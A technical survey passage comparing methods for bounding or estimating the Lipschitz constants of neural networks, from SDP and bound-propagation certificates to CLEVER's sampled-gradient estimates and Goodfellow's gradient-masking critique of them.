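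1 − s₁s₂ = (1 − s₁) + s₁(1 − s₂).

A linear program finds the smallest λ for a given list of products, because matching coefficients on the two sides gives linear equations. Allowing products of more factors gives a hierarchy of larger programs whose bounds approach the polynomial's true maximum. Adding squares of polynomials to the list turns the linear programs into SDPs. Sulehman and Mu (2024) note in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that an earlier SDP for networks with one hidden layer is a special case of LiPopt.

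The number of products soon becomes unmanageable, reaching about 1.4 million for 100 gates and up to three factors per product. LiPopt reduces this number by using the network's connections. Two gates appear in the same term of the polynomial only if some path runs through both neurons, so most products are unnecessary when each neuron has few connections. Far fewer can be left out when the network is fully connected. Even the polynomial's exact maximum would only be the formal constant, since the gates vary independently. For l2 perturbations, Xue and colleagues report that LipSDP has given tighter bounds than LiPopt in experiments.

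### Convolutions

Instead of unrolling a convolution into a weight matrix that grows with the image, *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* treats it as a system that moves along the image and remembers the last few inputs. Take the kernel (1, 1), whose output at position t is x_t + x_{t−1}. At every position,

4x_t² − (x_t + x_{t−1})² = (x_t − x_{t−1})² + 2x_t² − 2x_{t−1}².

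When we add this up over all positions, the last two terms cancel between neighbouring positions. With zeros before the first position, the remaining sum is non-negative, so the norm of the layer is at most 2 for an input of any length. Control engineers call 2x_t² a storage function. The solver optimizes storage functions and activation multipliers together, and the size of its problem depends on the kernel size and the number of channels but not on the image size.

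Sulehman and Mu keep the unrolled matrix but divide the output of a block of convolutional layers into a d-by-d grid, where each cell depends only on a patch of the input. LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant of each cell separately, and the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of these bounds is supposed to bound that of the whole block. On random networks, combining this method with cuts between layers took 55% less solving time on average than cuts between layers alone.

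However, the combined value can be too small, because neighbouring patches share pixels and the formula does not account for this. For example, a 2-by-2 filter of ones maps a 3-by-3 image to four output pixels. If the output is divided into single pixels, each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the formula gives 64^(1/4), or about 2.83. But the image with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1) has length 6, and the filter maps it to four 9s, which have length 18. The true norm is therefore at least 3.

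The square root of the sum of the squares is a valid replacement, and it is at most √d times larger for each block. For a small MNIST network, Sulehman and Mu report a reduction from a product bound of 91.3 to about 65.8. The correction could cancel that reduction even with a single block and d = 2. For a CIFAR-10 network, they report a reduction from 373 million to 1.48 million, so a valid bound would probably still be well below the product.

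### Slope limits from a region

The ECLipsE variants described so far let each neuron's slope take any value between 0 and 1. In a small region around one input, many neurons have much narrower slope limits. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) build these limits into the recursion in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. At each layer, they use the information carried forward from earlier layers to bound the range of each pre-activation over an l2 ball, tighten the slope limits, and then compute the next matrix. The 2024 recursion assumes that every lower limit is zero, so they derived a more general one. The new recursion also has a closed-form version that needs no SDP.

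In the example network, the three neurons have fixed slopes of 1, 1 and 0 within 0.5 of x = 1.5. The local bound is therefore 0, and the certified radius is the full 0.5, twice what global LipSDP gives. If the region is widened to 0.75, the second and third neurons become unstable again and the bound returns to 2. Xu and Sivaranjani find that their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre as the region shrinks.

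### Networks in feedback loops

A network that controls a machine receives the machine's state as input, and its output changes that state. One can prove that this feedback loop is stable by replacing the network with its Lipschitz bound and checking that a disturbance shrinks with each pass around the loop. This is fast but discards all information about direction. The full SDP keeps that information, but its matrix grows with every layer.

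Wang, Seiler and colleagues combine the two by running a fast method such as ECLipsE-Fast through all layers but the last and keeping the matrix it carries forward, not only the final number. The remaining SDP covers the machine and the last two layers. For a controller with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the network contributes 200 rows to the SDP instead of 10,000. A solution proves that two runs from different starting states converge to each other. It also gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole loop, which limits how strongly a difference in disturbances can affect the loop's output.

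### The largest networks so far

The next table lists the largest networks in the tests above. Their true Lipschitz constants are unknown, so the last column compares each bound with the product bound. Where that comparison comes from a smaller network, the table gives that network's size.

| Method | Largest network | Time | Hardware | Share of product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron, uncut | 1 layer of 3,000 | 735 s | 9 cores, 16 GB | 80% (20 layers of 100) |
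| LipSDP-Neuron, cut | 500 layers of 100 | 708 s | 9 cores, 16 GB | not reported |
| Chordal version | 49 layers of 50 | shown only in plots | 28 cores, 125 GB | same as LipSDP |
| ECLipsE | 100 layers of 160 | under 30 min | 12-core laptop, 16 GB | 61% (100 layers of 100) |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 | 15.6 s | 12-core laptop, 16 GB | 85% (50 layers of 100) |
| ECLipsE-GC | 100 layers of 160 | shown only in plots | not stated | 71% (100 layers of 100) |
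| LipDiff, as run by Xu and Sivaranjani | 75 layers of 80 | 532 s | two A100s, 512 GB | 1,858% |
| Sulehman and Mu | CIFAR-10 network, about 17,000 neurons | 445 s | 20 cores, 120 GB | 0.4%, by the unsafe formula |

Except for the CIFAR-10 network, the percentages are for networks with random weights. The gains also shrink as the layers get wider. At 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 62% of the product bound for a width of 20 and 85% for a width of 100. At a width of 1,000, ECLipsE-Fast is the only one of these methods that is still fast, but its bound is probably only slightly tighter than the product bound.

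## Local bounds from the Jacobian over an input region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local tightens its bound by using information about which neurons cannot switch near a given input. The methods in this section use the same information without semidefinite programming. They enclose every Jacobian that can occur in the input region and bound the largest norm among them. They can handle networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

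### The common recipe

The first step, as in LipBaB, is to compute pre-activation bounds over the region. These fix the gates of the stable neurons, while the gate of each unstable neuron may take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Substituting the gates into the chain-rule product W_K D_{K−1} … D₁ W₁ gives a set of matrices that contains every Jacobian in the region, including the generalized Jacobians at points where the network is not differentiable. Any upper bound on the norms in this set is therefore a local Lipschitz bound. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the gate values are replaced by the range of the activation's derivative between the pre-activation bounds.

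In the example network, no gate can switch within 0.4 of x = 1.5, so the slope there is exactly 0 and the certificate covers the whole region. The same holds for every radius up to 0.5.

At radius 0.75, the true local constant is 1, but the recipe gives the slope interval [0, 2] because it allows the third neuron to be on while the second is off, which is impossible. The best certified radius therefore stays at 0.5, and even the exact constant would not improve it.

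### Adding up the slopes along the way

The certificate stops at 0.5 because it applies the largest slope in the ball to the whole path from the centre. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, avoid this. A point at distance t from the centre lies in the ball of radius t, so the slope there is at most L(t), a Lipschitz bound for that smaller ball. Adding up the slopes along the path gives

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt

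for every x within distance R of the centre x₀. The certificate holds as long as the integral is below the margin.

In the example network, L(t) is 0 up to t = 0.5 and 2 beyond it, so the integral is 2(R − 0.5). It reaches the margin of 0.5 at R = 0.75, which raises the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.75. With the exact local constant of 1, the certified radius would be 1, the true distance to the decision boundary. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divide the radius into 30 steps and use the bound at the outer end of each step, which can only overestimate the integral. This requires a separate Jacobian bound for every step.

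### Fast-Lip

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bound each entry of the gradient separately. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes the product of its input and output weights when it is on, and nothing when it is off. Neurons that stay on throughout the input region contribute a fixed amount, while unstable neurons may be on or off depending on the input. The upper bound on the entry is the sum of the fixed contributions and all the positive products from unstable neurons. The lower bound uses the negative products instead.

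For a deeper network, Fast-Lip repeats this layer by layer, using the intervals from the previous step in place of one set of weights. It then takes the largest possible absolute value of each entry and computes the dual norm of the resulting vector.

This can overestimate the norm even when every interval is exact, because the entries can reach their bounds at different gate values. For example, max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its gradient is (s, 1 − s), where s is the gate. The l1 norm of this gradient is always 1, but if the neuron is unstable, each entry can be as large as 1, so Fast-Lip gives a bound of 2.

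Weng and colleagues measured the average l-infinity radius that Fast-Lip certified on 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen competing class. The table compares these radii with those from the product bound and with the smallest perturbations that an attack found. The times are per image on one processor core.

| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Attack | Fast-Lip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
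| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.129 | 0.22 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.148 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.130 | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | under 0.00001 | 0.00030 | 0.024 | 78 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | under 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.022 | 29 s |

The ratio of the attack's distance to the Fast-Lip radius grows from 5 at two layers to about 270 at seven. The true distance to the decision boundary lies between the two. On networks with only 20 neurons per layer, an exact solver could find that distance, which was 2.9 times the Fast-Lip radius with two layers and 4.8 times with three.

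For l2 perturbations, Fast-Lip was sometimes worse than the product bound. On the four-layer MNIST network, the product bound certified an average radius of 0.177 and Fast-Lip only 0.065. Fast-Lip adds up worst cases entry by entry, while a spectral norm reflects that a matrix cannot stretch every direction equally. With enough unstable neurons, the looseness from adding up worst cases can outweigh the benefit of knowing some of the gates.

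### RecurJac

Fast-Lip also loses information between layers. Suppose an input feeds two neurons that are always on, with weights 2 and −1, and both feed one unstable neuron, each with weight 1. If the unstable neuron's gate is s and its output weight is 1, the slope of the network is 2s − s = s, which is between 0 and 1. Fast-Lip works backwards from the output and bounds the gradient at each of the first two neurons between 0 and 1. It then treats the two gradients as independent, although both equal s, and gets the interval [−1, 2] for the slope.

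RecurJac avoids this when the sign of a gradient is known. Here s is never negative, so the algorithm can combine the weights first, 2 − 1 = 1, and then multiply by s to get the correct interval. If one of the earlier neurons were unstable, the sign of its weight would determine whether its worst gate is 0 or 1. RecurJac fixes such gates at their worst values and merges the weight matrices on either side. This leaves the same problem for a network with one fewer layer, so the algorithm can repeat the step.

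For l-infinity perturbations, RecurJac applies the same idea to the norm of the gradient. Gradient entries with known signs need no absolute values, so RecurJac adds them up before bounding the total. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient entries are s and 1 − s, which sum to 1, so the bound is exact.

On a network with H layers, RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one bound on a single core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. Running the recursion forwards from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but took one to five hours.

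RecurJac improved the certified radius over Fast-Lip most on a four-layer MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. Against the runner-up class, the average l-infinity radius rose from 0.042 to 0.074. For an ordinarily trained network of the same size, it rose from 0.016 to 0.021.

### Backpropagation as a second network

When a gradient can have either sign, RecurJac falls back on intervals. Shi, Wang and colleagues replace these intervals with linear bounds in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They treat backpropagation as a second network attached to the first. This second network starts from the last weight matrix, multiplies by the gates and weights of each earlier layer in turn, and ends with the norm of the Jacobian. The gates depend on the pre-activations in the original network. Linear bound propagation, which verifiers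 normally use to bound a network's outputs, can then bound the norm.

The main difficulty is the product of an uncertain gate a and an uncertain gradient g. If g lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and a lies between 0 and 1, then

|l| · (g − u)/(u − l) ≤ a·g ≤ u · (g − l)/(u − l).

Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines gives a tighter bound anywhere inside the interval. RecurJac uses only the constant bounds l ≤ a·g ≤ u. If g lies between −1 and 1, the two lines are always 1 apart, while RecurJac's bounds are 2 apart.

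More importantly, the linear bounds still contain g, so later terms can cancel it. Suppose two unstable neurons receive the same gradient g, between −1 and 1, and the input feeds them with weights 1 and −1. The slope of the network is a₁g − a₂g, which can never exceed 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, because it lets g be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. The linear bounds give

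a₁g − a₂g ≤ (g + 1)/2 − (g − 1)/2 = 1.

If both neurons are always on, the slope is g − g = 0. Linear propagation computes this exactly, but RecurJac gives a bound of 2 because it uses the interval whenever the sign of g is unknown.

The last step is to bound the norm, which for l-infinity perturbations is a sum of absolute values. Shi and colleagues bound each absolute value from above by the straight line through its values at the two ends of the interval.

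Linear relaxation does not help with the example network. With a single hidden layer, the gradient reaching each neuron is a fixed output weight, so there is no uncertain gradient to relax. The slope interval at radius 0.75 is still [0, 2] because the method also treats the gates as independent.

### Branching on unstable neurons

If time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten the bound by branch and bound. As in LipBaB, they repeatedly take the case with the largest bound and split it at an unstable neuron. They choose the neuron by estimating how much the split would tighten the bound, using the gap between the two straight lines and the weight the bound gives to that neuron.

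As Shi and colleagues describe their search, a split leaves the limits of the other neurons unchanged. In the example network at radius 0.75, this would leave the impossible case with the second neuron off and the third on, and the bound would remain 2 after every split. LipBaB cuts the input region at x = 1 and so finds the exact constant of 1. This difference may explain why, on a small four-layer network, the search by Shi and colleagues ended with a bound of 12.36 after 16 seconds, well before its 60-second limit. LipMIP took 382 seconds to find the exact constant, 12.32.

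### Measured bounds on image classifiers

Shi and colleagues computed local l-infinity bounds around the first 100 test images of three datasets. One MNIST network was fully connected, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, and the other was convolutional, with about 9,000 hidden neurons. The two CIFAR-10 networks had about 54,000 and 94,000 hidden neurons. All the networks were trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the average bounds computed without branching.

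| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time for linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5.0 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional + 2 full layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional + 2 full | 1,707,000 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional + 2 full | 365,293,000 | 12,502,000 | 1,049,000 | 30 s |
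| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional + 2 full | 1,512,000 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional + 2 full | 87,149,000 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The original RecurJac program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues ran its interval relaxation in their own program. RecurJac took 0.22 seconds on the small MNIST network, faster than linear relaxation, but 115 seconds on the convolutional one because it had to store the convolutions as full matrices.

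Branching lowered the bound for the small MNIST network from 688 to 397 in 52 seconds. LipBaB reached 948 in about a minute. LipMIP timed out after two minutes with an upper bound of 14,219, more than four times the product bound. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459, because fixing the states of a few gates makes little difference in a network with thousands of neurons.

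Most of these bounds are still too large for useful certification. By the margin theorem for l-infinity, a margin of 10 and a bound of 397 give a radius of 0.0126, about three brightness steps. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the same margin gives a radius of about a fifteenth of one step. Smaller regions would have lower bounds, but the certificate cannot extend beyond the region. Shi and colleagues report that their method does not yet scale to ImageNet networks with tens of convolutional layers, and they expect its bounds to be looser in the l2 norm.

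### How the bounds loosen as the region grows

More neurons become unstable as the region grows, and each one widens the set of possible Jacobians. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives l-infinity bounds for four radii.

| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact if finished) | 15.49 | 15.71 | 102.64, unfinished | 244.47, unfinished |
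| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Linear relaxation | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Linear relaxation with branching | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| LipSDP, converted from l2 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| Product bound | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

At radius 0.01, all the local methods find the exact constant. By radius 0.2, RecurJac and linear relaxation give looser bounds than the product bound, which holds for all inputs and takes almost no time to compute. LipSDP gives the tightest bound of all, even after a conversion that multiplies its bound by √16 = 4.

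The local bound can be worse than the product bound in the table, even though interval bounds on the entries of the Jacobian never exceed the product of the layers' l-infinity norms. The table's product bound therefore presumably uses spectral norms, converted to l-infinity like LipSDP's. This would match the l2 results for Fast-Lip, where spectral norms give tighter bounds than entry-by-entry bounds once many gates are uncertain.

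As the input region grows, every neuron that can switch eventually becomes unstable. The bound then stops rising and holds globally. Zhang and colleagues found that RecurJac's bound levelled off in this way on networks with five to ten layers, at a value still orders of magnitude below the product bound they used for comparison.

### Bounds cheap enough for training

Training needs a bound for every image in every pass through the data, so even a few seconds per image is too slow. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a local version of the product bound. If a neuron is off throughout the region, the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. It then multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns cannot raise a spectral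 norm, so the result is never worse than the ordinary product bound.

At radius 0.4 in the example network, the method deletes the third neuron. The remaining matrices are the column (1, 1) and the row (1, −1), each with norm √2, so the bound is 2. The true local constant is 0 because the first two gates are fixed at 1 and their contributions cancel, but the method does not use this. The certified radius at x = 1.5 is 0.25, compared with 0.167 for the global product bound.

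Huang and colleagues also change the network so that the method can delete more neurons. They cap each ReLU at a trainable threshold. A neuron whose input stays above the threshold throughout the region has a constant output, so the method can delete it too. An extra term in the training loss pushes neurons' inputs to stay below zero or above the threshold.

They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, at an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. BCP, an earlier training method that relies on a global Lipschitz bound, reached 51.3% certified robust accuracy and 65.7% accuracy on clean images. Training with the local bound raised these to 54.3% and 70.7%. Applying the local bound to the finished BCP network raised its certified accuracy only to 51.8%, so most of the gain came from training with the bound. With MaxMin activations in place of ReLU,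 certified accuracy reached 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

The spectral norms come from power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below. Huang and colleagues save the vector from the previous pass for every image and layer, so that two steps are enough during training. When they started from random vectors instead, two steps produced a network with 76.7% clean accuracy and 69.0% accuracy under attack, but only 0.5% certified accuracy, because training had lowered the underestimates instead of the true norms. For the final evaluation, they ran power iteration until the vector had nearly stopped changing, which took 137 steps on average for one of the layers. This makes a large error unlikely, but the result is still not a proven upper bound.

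The final evaluation also needed the slower local bound for only 13.8% of the images. The global bound had already certified 51.0%, and on the other 35.2% the network was wrong or an attack succeeded.

### Signs, monotonicity and control

Bounds on individual entries of the Jacobian can also be used to prove that an output always increases with a given input. This holds throughout a region if the derivative with respect to that input is positive everywhere there. Shi and colleagues checked this for a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income, varying one feature over its full range and keeping the others fixed. They proved that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, compared with 95 using RecurJac. For age, they proved the same for 40 people, compared with 32 using RecurJac.

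Control engineers need similar proofs for neural control barrier functions. Such a function B assigns a number to each state of a machine, and every state with B(x) ≥ 0 must be safe. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. Then B is valid if, at every state with B(x) ≥ 0,

∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + α·B(x) ≥ 0

for some positive constant α. The first two terms are the fastest rate at which the controller can make B rise. On the boundary, where B is zero, the controller must at least be able to stop B from falling, so it can keep the machine in the safe states forever. A Lipschitz bound limits only the length of the gradient, whereas this condition also depends on its direction.

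Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, therefore bound each entry of the gradient by linear functions of the state. They first bound the derivative of each activation by linear functions of its pre-activation. This keeps some of the connection between gates and inputs that the earlier methods discard. Multiplying the layers' Jacobians then produces products of two uncertain numbers p and q. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

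pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Similar inequalities, known as McCormick relaxations, give the upper bounds, and the same technique also applies to the products of the gradient with f and g.

The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and checks the condition on each one. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the simplex at its longest edge and checks both parts. The opposite bounds can prove that the condition fails somewhere, which shows that B is not valid.

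Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks, which used tanh activations, on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. Two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a solver that works on the nonlinear formulas directly. A network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds and 9,142 simplices, while dReal timed out. The slowest was another network with two layers of 64 neurons, which took 36 minutes and about three million simplices.

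## Estimates from sampled gradients, and why they certify nothing

The methods in the last section enclose every Jacobian in a region, and on large networks the resulting bound is loose. The gradient at a single point is exact and takes only one backward pass, however large the network. One can therefore compute gradients at many random points and estimate the local Lipschitz constant from the largest ones. This estimate can be informative, but it cannot certify robustness, because the network may be steeper somewhere between the samples.

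### How CLEVER works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known estimate of this kind, CLEVER. Let g be the predicted class's logit minus that of a competing class. CLEVER draws 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius R around the input, computes the dual norm of g's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest. It does this 500 times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Under this distribution, a maximum is at most y with probability

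exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

The parameters b and c set the scale and shape, and a is the endpoint, which no maximum can exceed. CLEVER takes the fitted endpoint as the local Lipschitz constant. Its score is the smaller of g/a and R, the same formula as in Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate.

On ResNet-50, one batch of 1,024 gradients took 5 seconds, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for each image and competing class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

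Wood and Zhang had fitted the same distribution in 1996, but to slopes between pairs of points. This works badly when the function has many inputs, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. For a linear function of 784 inputs, the slope between two random points is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's l2 norm. CLEVER uses gradients, which give the steepest direction at each point, so only its choice of points is random. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still recommends the pairwise version for estimating the Lipschitz constant of an unknown system from recorded data.

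### What extreme value theory requires

The fit relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the maximum of n independent samples, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges to a limit that is not concentrated at a single value, the limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists.

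Weng and colleagues argue that the limiting distribution must have a finite endpoint because the gradient norm is bounded, but some bounded distributions have a Gumbel limit, which has no endpoint. If a is the true maximum, a reverse Weibull limit requires the probability of exceeding a − t to shrink roughly like a power of t as t approaches zero. This condition concerns values arbitrarily close to a, where a finite sample may contain no points.

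ReLU networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The same is true at any depth, because there are finitely many activation patterns. The largest value therefore has a positive probability, and the maximum of a large enough batch equals it almost surely. Extrapolating from such a batch is unnecessary, and the theorem does not justify extrapolating from a smaller one.

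Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed maxima with the fitted distribution. Depending on the network and norm, the test failed to reject the fit for 93% to 100% of images. But the test can only detect a poor fit where there are samples. Suppose two networks compute the same function except in a region that fills a billionth of the ball, where the second is a thousand times steeper. The probability that all 512,000 samples miss this region is 99.95%. If they do, both networks have the same maxima, and therefore the same fit and score.

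### A lower bound and an extrapolation

The largest sampled gradient norm is a valid lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, just as a power iteration estimate is a lower bound on a matrix norm. The fitted endpoint is at least as large as every maximum used in the fit, but it can be too low or too high, as it was in Jordan and Dimakis's comparison with exact values.

In the example network, the ball of radius 0.6 around x = 1.5 is the interval from 0.9 to 2.1. The slope is 0 on the plateau, which fills five sixths of the interval, and 1 elsewhere, so the local Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten uniform samples all land on the plateau with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. In that case the largest sampled slope is 0, and using it as the constant gives a radius of 0.6, while the exact constant gives 0.5.

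The claim is true because no perturbation smaller than 0.6 changes the prediction, but the samples do not prove it. With a ball of radius 1.1, all ten samples land on the plateau about once in 2,700 attempts. When they do, the same calculation gives a radius of 1.1, which is too large because the prediction flips at a distance of 1.

### Why high dimension makes it worse

With one input, 1,024 samples would almost certainly find the steep parts of this interval. Suppose instead that the network receives 784 inputs but uses only the first. In an l2 ball of radius 0.6, the slope is 1 only where the first input has changed by more than 0.5. A random point's distance from the centre is spread over all 784 inputs, so the first typically changes by about 0.02. The chance that a sample lands on a steep part falls from one in six to less than 10⁻²⁰³. The local constant is still 1, because a perturbation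 can change the first input alone by up to 0.6.

The entries of a random point in an l-infinity ball vary independently, so a large change in a single entry is common. But if a steep region requires ten particular entries to be in the outer sixth of their ranges, a sample lands there only about once in 60 million draws.

Uniform samples also miss the area close to the image. Weng and colleagues sampled from an l2 ball of radius R = 5, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. Almost every random point in that ball lies more than 4.95 from the centre, and the chance that even one of 512,000 samples falls closer is about two in a hundred million. Yet an attack on their convolutional CIFAR-10 network reached the runner-up class at an average distance of 0.188. CLEVER's estimate for these images therefore came from gradients at points much farther from the image than those the attack found.

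### Scores larger than known adversarial examples

CLEVER scores are often plausible. For one ImageNet photograph of a bustard, the project's web page reports a score of 0.132 against the class "ptarmigan", and an attack needed a larger perturbation, 0.160. But a score is wrong as a robustness guarantee if an attack succeeds at a smaller distance. For l2 perturbations of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, this happened on 15% to 25% of images, depending on how Weng and colleagues chose the competing class. For MobileNet and ResNet-50 it happened on at most 4%. The remaining scores may also be too high, because the attack does not necessarily find the nearest adversarial example.

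On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262.

### The gradient masking critique

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how to make such failures arbitrarily bad. Gradient masking means making a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Goodfellow's example rounds every input with the staircase function ceil(cx)/c before passing it to an ordinary network. With c = 255, the rounding barely affects the images, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of 0 and returns the full radius R.

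If the example network rounds its input this way with c = 10, the prediction at x = 1.5 still flips at a distance of 1, but CLEVER with R = 5 would give a score of 5.

The staircase has jumps, so it falls outside CLEVER's stated scope of Lipschitz functions. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow linear ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz but with an enormous constant. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the gradient is zero at all 512,000 sample points for a 784-pixel image with probability 99.96%.

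Goodfellow adds that computers round numbers, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. Rounding can also turn the tiny gradient of a saturated sigmoid into exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning in these cases, so a user cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate, and Goodfellow argues that an estimate like CLEVER's does not count as a bound.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences presented at one conference relied on a form of masking. CLEVER's experiments probably include another case. The table gives average l2 distances for two MNIST networks, one of which uses bounded ReLUs, whose output is constant above a threshold.

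| Competing class | Attack, ordinary network | CLEVER, ordinary network | Attack, bounded ReLU | CLEVER, bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 2.377 | 1.257 | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| Random | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| Runner-up | 1.504 | 0.987 | 1.404 | 1.583 |

Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that bounded ReLUs made the network more robust. But the attack needed slightly smaller perturbations than with ordinary ReLUs, and for all three choices of class the average score exceeded the average attack distance. The scores probably rose because a bounded ReLU has zero gradient above its threshold.

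### How far the reply meets the objection

On the web page for CLEVER's code, the developers called Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable". They argued that CLEVER is for designers who know the whole network. Automatic differentiation computes gradients from formulas, not from small differences between outputs, so rounding the outputs does not make the gradients zero.

This addresses rounding in general, but not the ramps. Between two ramps the true derivative is zero, and automatic differentiation correctly returns zero. It can also return zero for a saturated sigmoid, because the derivative formula uses the rounded output.

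Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, handle the staircase with a technique from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, applying the rounding when they compute the network's output but treating it as the identity when they compute the gradient. They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that mask gradients. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to three bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The transformations no longer inflated the score, and Weng and colleagues concluded that they had resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

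The technique works only if the user knows which part of the network masks the gradient and can bypass it. Goodfellow had already suggested that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it. The technique does not help when training produces flat regions inside the network, because there is no separate transformation to bypass.

The new score also applies to a different function from the one in use. Reducing an 8-bit channel to three bits rounds its brightness down to a multiple of 32. Changing a pixel from 31 to 32 therefore changes the network's input from 0 to 32, but the gradient calculation treats this as a change of one step. The full classifier may be much easier to fool than the score suggests.

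The same paper proposes a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the exact gradient at the input and estimates only the largest curvature in the ball, by running power iteration at sampled points. The formula would give a valid certificate if it used a proven upper bound on the curvature. Sampling leaves it with the same weakness as the original score, and power iteration can also underestimate the curvature at each sampled point.

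### What statistical guarantees cover

Random samples can bound the share of the ball where the gradient norm exceeds the largest sampled value. If that share were more than ε, n independent samples would all miss the region with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 512,000 samples, we can therefore be 99.9% confident that the share is at most about 0.0014%, but the gradient norm there may be arbitrarily large. In the example network, ten samples with slope 0 give 95% confidence that at most 26% of the interval has a steeper slope. The true share is 17%.

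Control engineers use guarantees of this type in the scenario approach, which replaces a condition on all points with the same condition on a finite sample. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that assuming Lipschitz continuity can remove the exceptional share ε. If the samples are random, a confidence level remains. Applying this to the largest gradient norm would require a limit on how fast the gradient changes. No such limit exists for a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps at every crease. Even for a smooth network, halving the spacing of a grid over 784 inputs multiplies the number of points by 2⁷⁸⁴.

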